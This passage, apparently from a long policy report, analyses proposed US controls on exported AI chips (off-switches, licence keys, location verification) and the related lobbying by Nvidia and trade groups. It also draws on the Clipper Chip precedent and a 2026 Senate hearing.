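Nobody can do this when the key is in the wiring. If every copy of the private key were lost, the chips would stop for good when their licences ran out. A hundred thousand chips at $30,000 each would become $3 billion of scrap. Longer licences would give the owners time to move their work elsewhere but couldn't bring back the key. A sensible designer would wire in a second public key and keep its private key offline in a vault. Anderson and Fuloria report that Microsoft does much the same for signed Windows updates. A second key makes a total loss less likely, but nothing could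 restore the chips if both private keys were lost.

Other security hardware can have permanent flaws too. Ansari cites a warning that if researchers break an algorithm built into security hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware. This applies to the protected modes already on sale. Reber gives Spectre and Meltdown as examples of industry fixing its flaws quickly, but both were flaws in processor hardware. Companies reduced the danger with software and firmware updates that slowed some programs.

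Who is harmed also depends on the kind of bug. One that wrongly stops the chip hurts its owner, while one that lets the chip run without a licence weakens export controls but does the owner no harm.

### Hospitals and air-traffic control

Reber lists CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles among the products that use Nvidia's chips. Most of these have a chip inside them, whereas the proposals mainly cover data-centre chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the Chip Security Act stress that it excludes "edge" devices, which do their computing outside data centres. An off-switch with the same limits would not affect the processor inside a hospital scanner.

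However, a hospital may also send its scans to an AI model in a data centre, and that model would stop if its chips did. In *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, an essay from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Luke O'Grady argues that kill switches could endanger lives in health care and critical infrastructure if the affected systems had no proper backup.

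A hospital should never depend on a single data centre, which might burn down or lose power, but a second may not help if both need licences from the same office. Fires rarely hit two sites at once, while an expired licence could stop every site in a country within days. Reber's examples are mostly the wrong ones, but the danger behind them is real and will grow if more essential services come to depend on AI.

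A regulator could give hospitals longer licences, but smugglers would then have a reason to pose as hospitals.

### What happened to the Clipper Chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the US government feared criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps and persuaded the company to use a different chip. The government announced that chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the system behind it.

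Clipper encrypted calls with a strong cipher, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum to show that the field was valid. Police with a wiretap could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their halves of the chip's key, and decrypt the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a field with a valid checksum.

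Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA had given him a card containing a related chip to experiment with. In 1994 he found that the checksum was too short. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random fields until the chip accepted one. The call would then be fully encrypted, but the field would contain nothing the police could use.

NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective and that private companies were free not to use it. Few companies used it, and only AT&T made a full product with it. Much of the demand came from the government, which had agreed to buy a large number of units. Officials tried several revised versions of key escrow, then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules on encryption.

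Opponents of off-switches often misdescribe the flaw. O'Grady writes that it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", but according to Blaze, it let users keep the government out. Reber's claim that it let "malicious parties" tamper with the software is also misleading. Blaze worried that thieves would go after the government's store of keys, but that was a different problem, and he doesn't describe anyone stealing them.

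The comparison is still useful because Clipper, like an off-switch for smuggled chips, had to work against the device's owner, and the owner could get round it. That is better evidence that smugglers would escape an off-switch than that hackers would use it to attack hospitals. Another similarity, which Reber doesn't mention, is that the government let companies export strong encryption if they accepted Clipper, much as RAND and CNAS would ease export controls for chips with a lock.

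Chip licensing differs greatly from Clipper, though. Whoever held Clipper's keys could read private calls, but nobody could use a licensing key to see what a chip computes. Petrie's blocks with stored secrets are the most similar to Clipper, because the regulator would keep a copy of every secret. A thief could use those copies only to forge licences. Clipper's cipher was also classified, whereas researchers can study Petrie's designs.

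CAIS Action Fund rejects the analogy for location checks because the checks need no new hardware, can't read the customer's data, and would operate openly under the companies' control. Those are good reasons, but not all of them apply to an off-switch. Petrie's later design needs new circuits, and any compulsory licence takes control away from the owner.

Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a longer checksum. The store of keys was too tempting a target, and Clipper required expensive hardware while software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. Buyers of AI chips have no free substitute, so they might put up with a control that telephone customers refused.

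### Which mechanisms survive

Reber's argument is strongest against a command that stops chips remotely and weaker against expiring licences. Some mechanisms have nothing for an attacker to trigger.

| Mechanism | Effect of the argument | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret off-switch | Defeats it | Owners can't prepare for an attack and outside researchers can't check the design |
| Published stop command | Defeats it as a way to stop smuggling | The key is dangerous to honest owners, and smugglers can block the command |
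| Licence checked in firmware | Weakens it | An outage can stop lawful chips, but an update can replace a lost key |
| Licence checked in circuits | Weakens it further | Nobody can replace a key in the wiring |
| Fixed Set | Hardly affects a permanent limit | Outsiders have nothing to switch |
| Throttling on command | Weakens it | A false order could slow AI services severely, though other programs would suffer less |
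| Location checks and power meters | Doesn't affect them unless someone adds a lock | They can't stop a chip |

The Fixed Set becomes more vulnerable if someone can change the limit after the chip is sold. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether a regulator could change it remotely without giving attackers a way to bypass it.

Location checks carry the same risks as any program that communicates over a network. O'Grady worries that attackers could learn where sensitive chips are, or use the software to break in. CAIS Action Fund replies that the checks would use the attestation features that AI chips already have and couldn't change how a chip performs. That would limit the danger, but new code can still contain mistakes, and someone would have to test it.

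O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could block location checks by flooding the landmark servers with traffic. If the checks only produce reports, the result is a lot of false alarms. But if a region lock stops chips whenever their location can't be confirmed, attackers could use the same method to shut down lawful data centres without stealing a key.

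## The arguments from cost, lost sales and feasibility

Most of Nvidia's security argument doesn't apply to a location check that can't shut a chip down. The trade groups also object to the Chip Security Act on other grounds, saying that tracking may not work, would be expensive, and would lead foreign customers to buy elsewhere.

### The letter of July 2025

On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill. They included TechNet, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia. Transformer reported that they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process", led by NIST, before Congress passed anything.

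The associations pointed out that nobody had validated location tracking on a global scale or tested it against people trying to defeat it. They doubted that results from controlled demonstrations would hold for tens of millions of chips and servers, many already in use. Some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips couldn't answer a landmark server. A Chinese company could also avoid the checks by renting chips abroad or sending staff to use them there.

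The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) repeated the complaint in March 2026. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, chief executive John Neuffer opposed requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

The claim that this was "infeasible" was already hard to defend. In May 2025, two months before the letter, AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it could build a system to transmit limited data, including location. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company later showed customers location software privately. In December, Nvidia announced technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Nvidia, the SIA's best-known member, had therefore announced a partial solution three months before the SIA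 questioned whether one was possible. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is now in wide use. The phrase "on-chip" was also misleading, since even the bills of May 2025 allowed software and physical security measures.

Other companies seem to use similar methods. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes companies timing messages between servers to check which country their data is in. But a smuggler has a reason to falsify a chip's location, unlike a company checking its own equipment.

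"Untested" is therefore the stronger half of Neuffer's objection. IAPS expects motivated and sophisticated adversaries could get around the checks. It compares the checks to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells chip security technology, told Semiconductor Engineering that authenticated connections would solve the problem of false replies. That depends on the authentication key staying inside the chip.

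IAPS illustrates the method with real internet delays, using a landmark in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts a chip there within 933 km of Osaka and makes a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km, so the regulator would investigate. Both results are correct, but they are based on average delays between data centres, and nobody was trying to cheat.

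Later versions of the bill addressed several of the associations' complaints. The June 2026 text accepts audits at sites with no internet connection, leaves out most chips already abroad and allows more time. It also doesn't require Commerce to demand new hardware. Critics of the original deadline had noted that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that chipmakers could introduce the tracking features in as little as six months. TechNet still objects, correctly, that continuous tracking needs a permanent connection, but this objection doesn't apply to a weekly check or an annual audit.

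The associations were right that location checks don't stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, though BIS has since restricted that separately.

A NIST review would be useful, particularly if it measured false alarms and paid skilled attackers to try to fake a chip's location. But smuggling could continue while Congress waited for the results. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm supports the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, or nearly 12,000 a month. Commerce could require audits for risky buyers while NIST tested the timing method.

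The trade groups would rather BIS got more money to enforce the existing rules. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, supports raising the agency's 2027 budget by $215 million, or about 90 percent. Extra staff would help, but they would be more effective if they knew which data centres had chips missing.

### No estimate of the cost per chip

There appears to be no published estimate of the Act's cost per chip or per company. The associations warned of steep costs in their letter, and Neuffer called the features "complex, costly, and unproven", but neither gave a figure. Supporters have estimated the cost of the servers, which is only part of the total.

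| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | Under $1 million for several years | Setting up and running a software-based scheme |
| IAPS, later | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | 100 to 500 landmark servers |
| CBO | $12 million from 2026 to 2031 | Extra work at BIS |
| CBO | Under $214 million a year | Some companies' replies to government requests for information |
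| SIA and the other associations | None | |

CBO's figure of $214 million a year is a legal threshold for mandates on private companies, not a limit on the whole cost to industry. CBO doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate, because BIS doesn't have to grant the licence. It therefore didn't estimate what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms, which is the cost they complain about.

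IAPS's two figures differ because they assume different numbers of servers and different costs per server. In the 2024 report, IAPS estimated that several dozen servers would be enough, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It called these numbers "extremely tentative". Setting up 48 servers and running them for three years would cost between $360,000 and $1.1 million. The later estimate assumes up to ten times as many servers, at $25,000 a year each.

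Even the higher estimate, $12.5 million a year, is small per chip. If the scheme covered a million chips, it would cost $12.50 per chip each year, or $62.50 over five years, which is 0.2 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. If it covered only 100,000 chips, the five-year cost would be about 2 percent of the price.

Chipmakers would also have to pay to write and test the software, help customers whose chips failed the check, investigate missing replies and keep records. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update itself wouldn't be much work for Nvidia, but he was judging from outside the company.

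Delays could cost more than the servers. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years loses $500 in value for every month it waits in a warehouse. If new paperwork held up one chip in 40 for a month, the average cost would be $12.50 per chip, as much as the most expensive server network would cost per chip for a year. The trade groups could make their argument much stronger by estimating how long such delays would last.

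Lost sales would matter even more. A million chips at $30,000 each are worth $30 billion, so losing 1 percent of those sales would reduce American companies' revenue by $300 million, 24 times the highest estimate of the servers' annual cost.

### Customers who suspect American control

ITI (2025) argued in a letter to congressional leaders on 8 September 2025 that the Act would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free". It said American allies would have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private. TechNet adds that countries with strict data laws could think remote checks let Washington see into their infrastructure, even if the checks never accessed anyone's data. Those countries might then demand equipment under local control.

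Some evidence suggests that allies worry about this. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee on behalf of ITI that the EU was considering a proposal driven by fears of an American "kill switch". But that proposal is about dependence on foreign cloud services, and Congress hadn't passed the Chip Security Act when the proposal came up. It suggests that Europeans want less American control over their technology in general, but it doesn't show whether a location check would make them give up American chips.

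Flynn himself calls the allies' concerns about security and privacy unfounded. He accepts that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but he objects to the government requiring them to do so because this would create an impression of deeper American control.

He has a point, since a customer who is happy for Nvidia to know where its chips are might not want the Commerce Department to keep a record of their locations, as the June text would allow. Limiting how long the department may keep that record, and what else it may use it for, would probably reassure customers more than another promise that the checks are secure.

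These customers would also need another supplier. The Act covers Nvidia's American competitors too, so the main alternative is China. According to the Center for AI Safety, Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated Chinese demand for one Nvidia chip, the H20, was 1.8 million. Even triple that output would meet only a third of the demand, leaving nothing to export. The figures seem to date from 2025 and come from a supporter of the bill, and Huawei may now make far more. Still, Chinese chipmakers can't take many foreign customers from Nvidia until they have chips to spare, although Beijing could choose to export some anyway to gain influence.

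A buyer who fears foreign control may not trust Chinese chips either. A coalition letter published by FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, warned that Chinese memory chips could bring kill switches into US data centres. TechNet acknowledges that security concerns about Chinese technology remain high.

Flynn cites an SIA figure that about three-quarters of American chip companies' sales in 2023 were outside the United States, and says the companies reinvest much of the revenue at home. This shows why exports matter to the industry, but the sales figure includes chips for phones, cars and other products that the Act wouldn't cover.

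### What followed the H20 summons

China offers the clearest test of the lost-sales argument, because its government has publicly alleged that Nvidia's chips contain such controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that the company designed for China to comply with US export rules. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents.

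According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator alleged "vulnerabilities and backdoors". It noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely.

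The regulator's statement gives the trade groups some support. Cotton had introduced the bill in May, and the White House had recommended exploring location verification only eight days before the summons. The regulator was able to use these proposals against Nvidia even though no law required tracking. But dropping the Act now wouldn't stop Beijing from repeating the accusation, since it made the first one without any such law in force.

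A year later, in August 2026, Nvidia said that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero and that it expected no change in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times. We can't tell from that figure how much of the loss came from suspicion of tracking, because American restrictions and China's industrial policy were also hurting Nvidia's sales.

The US government had lifted a block on H20 sales about two weeks before the summons, so there were no normal sales just beforehand to compare with sales afterwards. BIS loosened its rules for the H200 in January 2026, but ASF and GeoComply point out that state-owned enterprises and military users still couldn't buy those chips, and that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits to China altogether. American rules therefore closed much of the market regardless of what Chinese buyers thought about tracking.

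They didn't close all of the market. To find out how much the rest mattered, one would need to know how many H200 licences BIS approved and how many of those chips Chinese companies ordered. If BIS approved very few, Washington caused most of the shortfall. If it approved many but Chinese companies ordered few chips, Beijing's policy or buyers' distrust would better explain it.

China also had its own reasons to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips. In its letter, ITI describes a Chinese plan to triple chip production and says that Beijing wants to remove American technology from its computer systems. A government with that goal would want companies to buy Chinese chips even if Nvidia's had no tracking. ITI also calls the growth in Chinese chipmaking a direct reaction to US export controls, so by ITI's own account, Nvidia's Chinese competitors were growing quickly before any tracking requirement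 existed.

Chinese companies have kept using Nvidia's chips where they can. ASF and GeoComply cite a CNAS estimate that smuggled chips provide up to 40 percent of China's capacity to train AI models and up to 30 percent of its capacity to run them. Other companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure more of this capacity before Washington tightened the rules.

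A company that seriously feared remote shutdown would be unlikely to depend on smuggled American chips, because Washington would most want to switch those off. Renting chips abroad is risky too, because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer without an off-switch in the chip. The Chinese government may still sincerely worry about Nvidia chips in important domestic systems, where a shutdown would do more damage.

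The H20 episode is good evidence that Beijing will use American tracking proposals against Nvidia, but it does little to show that the proposals cost Nvidia many sales. It is even less useful for predicting how countries such as Malaysia would react, because they have no domestic competitor to Nvidia, as China has in Huawei, to protect.

### Whether tracking would open more markets

Supporters of the Act argue that it would increase exports. In a letter that Senator Cotton's office (2026) released in March, the bill's lead sponsors told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that better ways to prevent diversion would "open new markets" for American companies. IAPS likewise thinks tracking could reduce the need for export restrictions on whole countries.

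On 18 June 2026, six companies made the same case in a letter to congressional leaders. According to NBC News, they predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. They also said the technology was feasible.

The six signatories have a financial interest in the bill. NBC News describes them as specialists in tracking shipments of sensitive technology and says they would probably benefit from the new requirements. It names three of them, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. On its product page *Location verification for export controls*, GeoComply offers checks based on signal delays for AI chips and data centres.

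By contrast, the SIA opposes the bill, although it represents the companies that would supposedly sell more chips. This is a reason to doubt the prediction, but not to dismiss it. A chipmaker receives the same price for a chip that is later smuggled to China as for one that stays in Malaysia, so it could lose sales if tracking stopped the smuggling. The SIA may oppose the bill for that reason as well as because it doubts that new markets would follow.

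The supporters' reasoning is most convincing for countries where BIS worries mainly about diversion. If an official is undecided about a licence for a large order from Malaysia, regular evidence that the chips are still there could make approval easier. That evidence wouldn't help much if the official was worried that a Chinese company would rent the chips.

CBO, by contrast, forecasts that the Act "would increase the number of export licenses that would be denied", though it doesn't estimate how many. Exports could still rise if BIS refused applicants who can't account for their chips and approved larger orders from those who can. But exporters would bear the cost of the mechanisms whether or not BIS became more willing to approve exports. CNAS's earlier proposal to reward chipmakers with specific market access would give them a better reason to accept that cost than a prediction from companies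 that sell tracking technology.

### If Chinese chips become good enough

As Chinese chips improve, the lost-sales argument gets stronger and controls on American chips can achieve less. Chinese developers would have little reason to smuggle American chips if they could buy all the computing power they needed at home.

The smuggling suggests that, for now, Chinese factories can't supply equally good chips in the same numbers. If they could, buyers wouldn't pay smugglers and risk losing their shipments. This also weakens ITI's argument, although a foreign company that only wants to run finished models might accept a Chinese chip long before a leading Chinese developer would.

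A Chinese chip can be useful without matching Nvidia's. FDD Action's letter calls the chips Huawei can design "capable if less efficient". If one did a third of the work of an H100, a developer would need 300,000 of them to replace 100,000 H100s, plus the electricity to run them. At 200,000 chips a year, Huawei would take 18 months to make that many, or six months if production tripled. So controls on American chips would lose their effect gradually as Chinese production grew, but they could still make a large training run slower and more expensive.

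If Chinese chips caught up at the start of 2030, a location check could still be useful for about two years, because the June text would require exported chips to have a mechanism by December 2027. Petrie's security blocks would probably not be widespread until at least mid-2032, which would be too late to keep Chinese developers short of computing power.

The checks also have little purpose if Washington stops trying to limit China's supply of AI chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned in 2025 that this might happen, according to Transformer. BIS loosened the rules for the H200 a few months later. But it has since restricted remote access, and The Straits Times reports growing support in Congress for further limits.

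Good Chinese chips would be less of a problem for domestic US rules, because the government could forbid American data centres from using chips without the required mechanism. For a treaty to work, China would have to build similar mechanisms into its own chips, and the United States would need a way to check that they worked.

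## The lobbying campaign and its results

Nvidia won the first big fight in Congress over AI chip exports in December 2025, when lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act, which the company opposed, out of the annual defence bill. A year later they were close to passing the Chip Security Act as part of the next defence bill, although Nvidia had been lobbying on it since 2025.

### What Nvidia spent

A company with its own lobbyists must file a disclosure report every three months. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on. The company doesn't have to divide the total among the bills or state which side it took. The reports therefore show that Nvidia lobbied on the Chip Security Act, but not how much it spent on that bill.

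Nvidia spent fairly little on lobbying before 2025. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. A year later it reported nearly $1 million for the same quarter. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, counted over $1.7 million for the first half of 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million for the whole year, seven times the 2024 total, which implies about $700,000 for 2024. Legis1 puts Nvidia's earlier spending at only $350,000 a year, but the two firms alone would have received $640,000 in 2024 if their fees were the same every quarter.

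Nvidia's spending then fell a little. Quiver Quantitative, a data company, published two notices of Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025, one giving $1.46 million and the other $1.44 million. Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives $1.25 million for the second quarter.

| Period | Nvidia's lobbying on all subjects | What happened to the chip bills |
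|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | About $0.7 million | Sponsors had not yet introduced the Chip Security Act |
| First half of 2025 | Just over $1.7 million | Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act |
| Second half of 2025 | About $3.2 million (by subtraction) | Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act |
| First half of 2026 | About $2.5 million | A House committee approved the Chip Security Act |

These sums are modest for a large technology company. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* counts $71 million in federal lobbying by eight companies in 2025. Nvidia accounted for about 7 percent of that total, while Meta spent $26 million.

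Nvidia's lobbying report for early 2026 covers five areas: trade, energy, competition and workforce policy, the computer industry, and defence. Under trade, the company lists the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act (on renting chips abroad) and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and give Congress more say over them. To rank issues, congress.wiki's *NVIDIA Corporation* divides each filing's amount equally among them, which would assign $258,000 of that quarter's spending to trade. Nothing in Nvidia's report supports an equal split. Trade may well have received most of the money, since it is the only area in which the company named any bills.

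The company must also list its lobbyists' previous government jobs, and Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter shows such jobs for four of the five people it names. Stewart Barber worked in the White House during Trump's first term. Zach Isakowitz was legislative director for Michael McCaul, who for part of that time chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles the chip bills. The other two, Flynn Rico-Johnson and David Shahoulian, had worked for Democrats in Congress. According to Legis1, Barber had also represented Intel on export controls, and Isakowitz had lobbied for the Semiconductor Industry Association.

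Some of Nvidia's influence would not show up in its lobbying totals. Trade groups employ their own lobbyists, and Nvidia's *Public Sector Government Affairs* lists TechNet and ITI, which both oppose the Chip Security Act, among the groups the company belongs to. Huang also lobbied in person. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That is about five times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025, though the gift doesn't prove he got anything in return.

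### Who lobbied for the bills

The Chip Security Act's supporters include advocacy groups such as CAIS Action Fund and FDD Action, and the six tracking companies that wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026. This side's spending is much harder to add up. The disclosure rules cover direct lobbying but not most of the cost of research reports and public letters, and American non-profits generally don't have to publish their donors' names.

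Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes its grants, which include several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety. The center's advocacy arm is CAIS Action Fund, but the grants don't show who paid for the Action Fund's work on this bill.

AI developers and other chipmakers lobbied too. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, among other subjects, and AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act. Anthropic has publicly argued for strict export controls and, as a large buyer of computing power, might also have gained from a rule that put American customers first. AMD's interests are closer to Nvidia's because it sells chips that the Chip Security Act would cover.

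Anthropic's lobbying spending reached $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, over 50% more than Nvidia's, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic also lobbies on many other subjects, so we can't tell from the available totals which side spent more on the chip bills.

### The GAIN AI Act and the $5 million

The GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to offer their chips to American companies before selling them abroad. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, championed it, and it had support in both parties. Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the act would be "detrimental" to the United States.

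Supporters of Banks's proposal wanted to attach it to the 2026 defence bill (the NDAA). Negotiators released a compromise text without it in December 2025, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports. Trump signed the law on 18 December, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

Eastland writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and that the White House backed the effort. This is good evidence that Nvidia helped defeat the bill, but not that it could have done so alone. The White House often presses for changes while the House and Senate reconcile their versions of the NDAA. White House support didn't guarantee success either, since the same negotiators left out a ban on state AI laws that Trump wanted.

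A year later, Banks confronted Huang at a Senate hearing. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Huang replied that he didn't know the details of the bill and didn't recall calling it detrimental.

Banks's figure is almost exactly what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025. The company's lobbyists also worked on the Chip Security Act and reported work on energy and competition policy, so the figure is too high for his bill alone. Congress considered that bill, the GAIN AI Act, mainly in the second half of the year, so about $3.2 million is a more sensible upper limit, and Nvidia probably spent much less.

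Banks's figure of "dozens of lobbyists" also looks high. Nvidia's reports for 2026 list five in-house lobbyists, and Legis1 counted another five at BGR Government Affairs, a firm Nvidia hired in 2025. Another outside firm, The Nickles Group, reported $320,000 across four filings. Other firms may also have worked for Nvidia, but the lobbyists identified here number closer to one dozen. Banks was right that Nvidia had sharply increased its lobbying and that his bill then failed.

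### From the committee to the defence bill

Nvidia's success did not last long in the House. On 21 January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had publicly opposed the bill, but the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, answered him in public and went ahead with it. Mast also said he had based part of the revised text on technical assistance from the administration.

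In March the committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, despite lobbying by Nvidia. Supporters cited the Super Micro charges, which the Justice Department had announced earlier that month, as a reason to pass the bill.

The next step was the Senate's version of the 2027 NDAA. On 15 July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that the senator republished, described plans to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders propose together. The Match Act would press allied countries to sell China less chipmaking equipment. All three bills faced "significant opposition in the tech industry", and the administration had not yet taken a public position.

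The defence bill moved slowly. Democrats voted against starting the Senate debate that week because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. Lawmakers were by then trying to combine the two (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

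The Senate's plans therefore included the Chip Security Act more than three months before the scandal that put Nvidia on the front pages. It was still unclear whether the bill would survive the negotiations that had removed the GAIN AI Act.

### How November changed the politics

On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that she was close to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped China obtain restricted chips.

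On 8 November, Huang acknowledged a relationship with her. He later told senators he did not believe she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive company information. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it and the Justice Department were still investigating. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

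Huang resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive 11 days later, after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. Lau and colleagues write that his return added momentum to the effort to put chip controls in the defence bill. On the day he returned, the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it.

The bills' sponsors used the scandal to push for passage. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, shared news of an investigation by Nvidia's board and wrote that it was time to get the bill "across the finish line." Banks and Warren made a similar appeal for the AI Overwatch Act, The Korea Times reported.

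The scandal's effect is difficult to separate from that of the midterm elections, which took place in the same few weeks. Democrats won both chambers, and Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, also publicly backed adding chip restrictions. After that, Nvidia could no longer rely on the leaders of either party in the House and began looking for Democratic lobbyists.

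The administration's record on exports also came under attack. On 19 November Mast released records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A lack of American licences therefore can't have been the main reason Nvidia sold so little to Chinese data centres that spring. But the numbers don't show whether Beijing, the buyers or the terms of sale held up the deliveries, or whether anyone was worried about tracking.

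### What Nvidia now supports

On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it would apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide, and it asked Congress to write those rules into law.

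This was a clear change of position. In July Nvidia had said that proposed limits aimed at remote access could have "a material impact on our business". In November The Information reported that the company had been one of the strongest voices in Washington against such limits. A Reuters explainer published in The Standard called its new openness to export limits "a notable shift".

But Nvidia did not endorse the Chip Security Act. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to set "appropriate limits" on which chips companies could sell to countries of concern, and how many, which leaves room to dispute what is appropriate. Nvidia's own tracking requirement also applies to only one class of customer, whereas the Act would cover restricted chips going to almost any foreign data centre, and Nvidia can drop its requirement at any time.

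The company also said it supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. This sounds much like the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which would have legally required sellers to give American buyers priority. That is why Banks asked Huang about it at the hearing.

After Nvidia's announcement, at least one reseller was open to tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, which has customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for honest buyers, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. One reseller can't speak for the whole market, and he was comparing tracking with the risk of getting no chips at all. But he saw tracking as a way to get American chips, whereas the trade groups predict that it will drive customers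 to Chinese ones.

### The hearing and the reported agreement

House members questioned Huang in private on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", and lawmakers said that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

At the public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that until recently he had not seen "Nvidia's place in geopolitics" clearly enough. He insisted that the company had followed the export rules and that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". That may be a fair defence against the charge that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, but it is also a good argument for tracking, because if the manufacturer loses track of its chips after two or three sales, someone needs another way to find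 out where they went.

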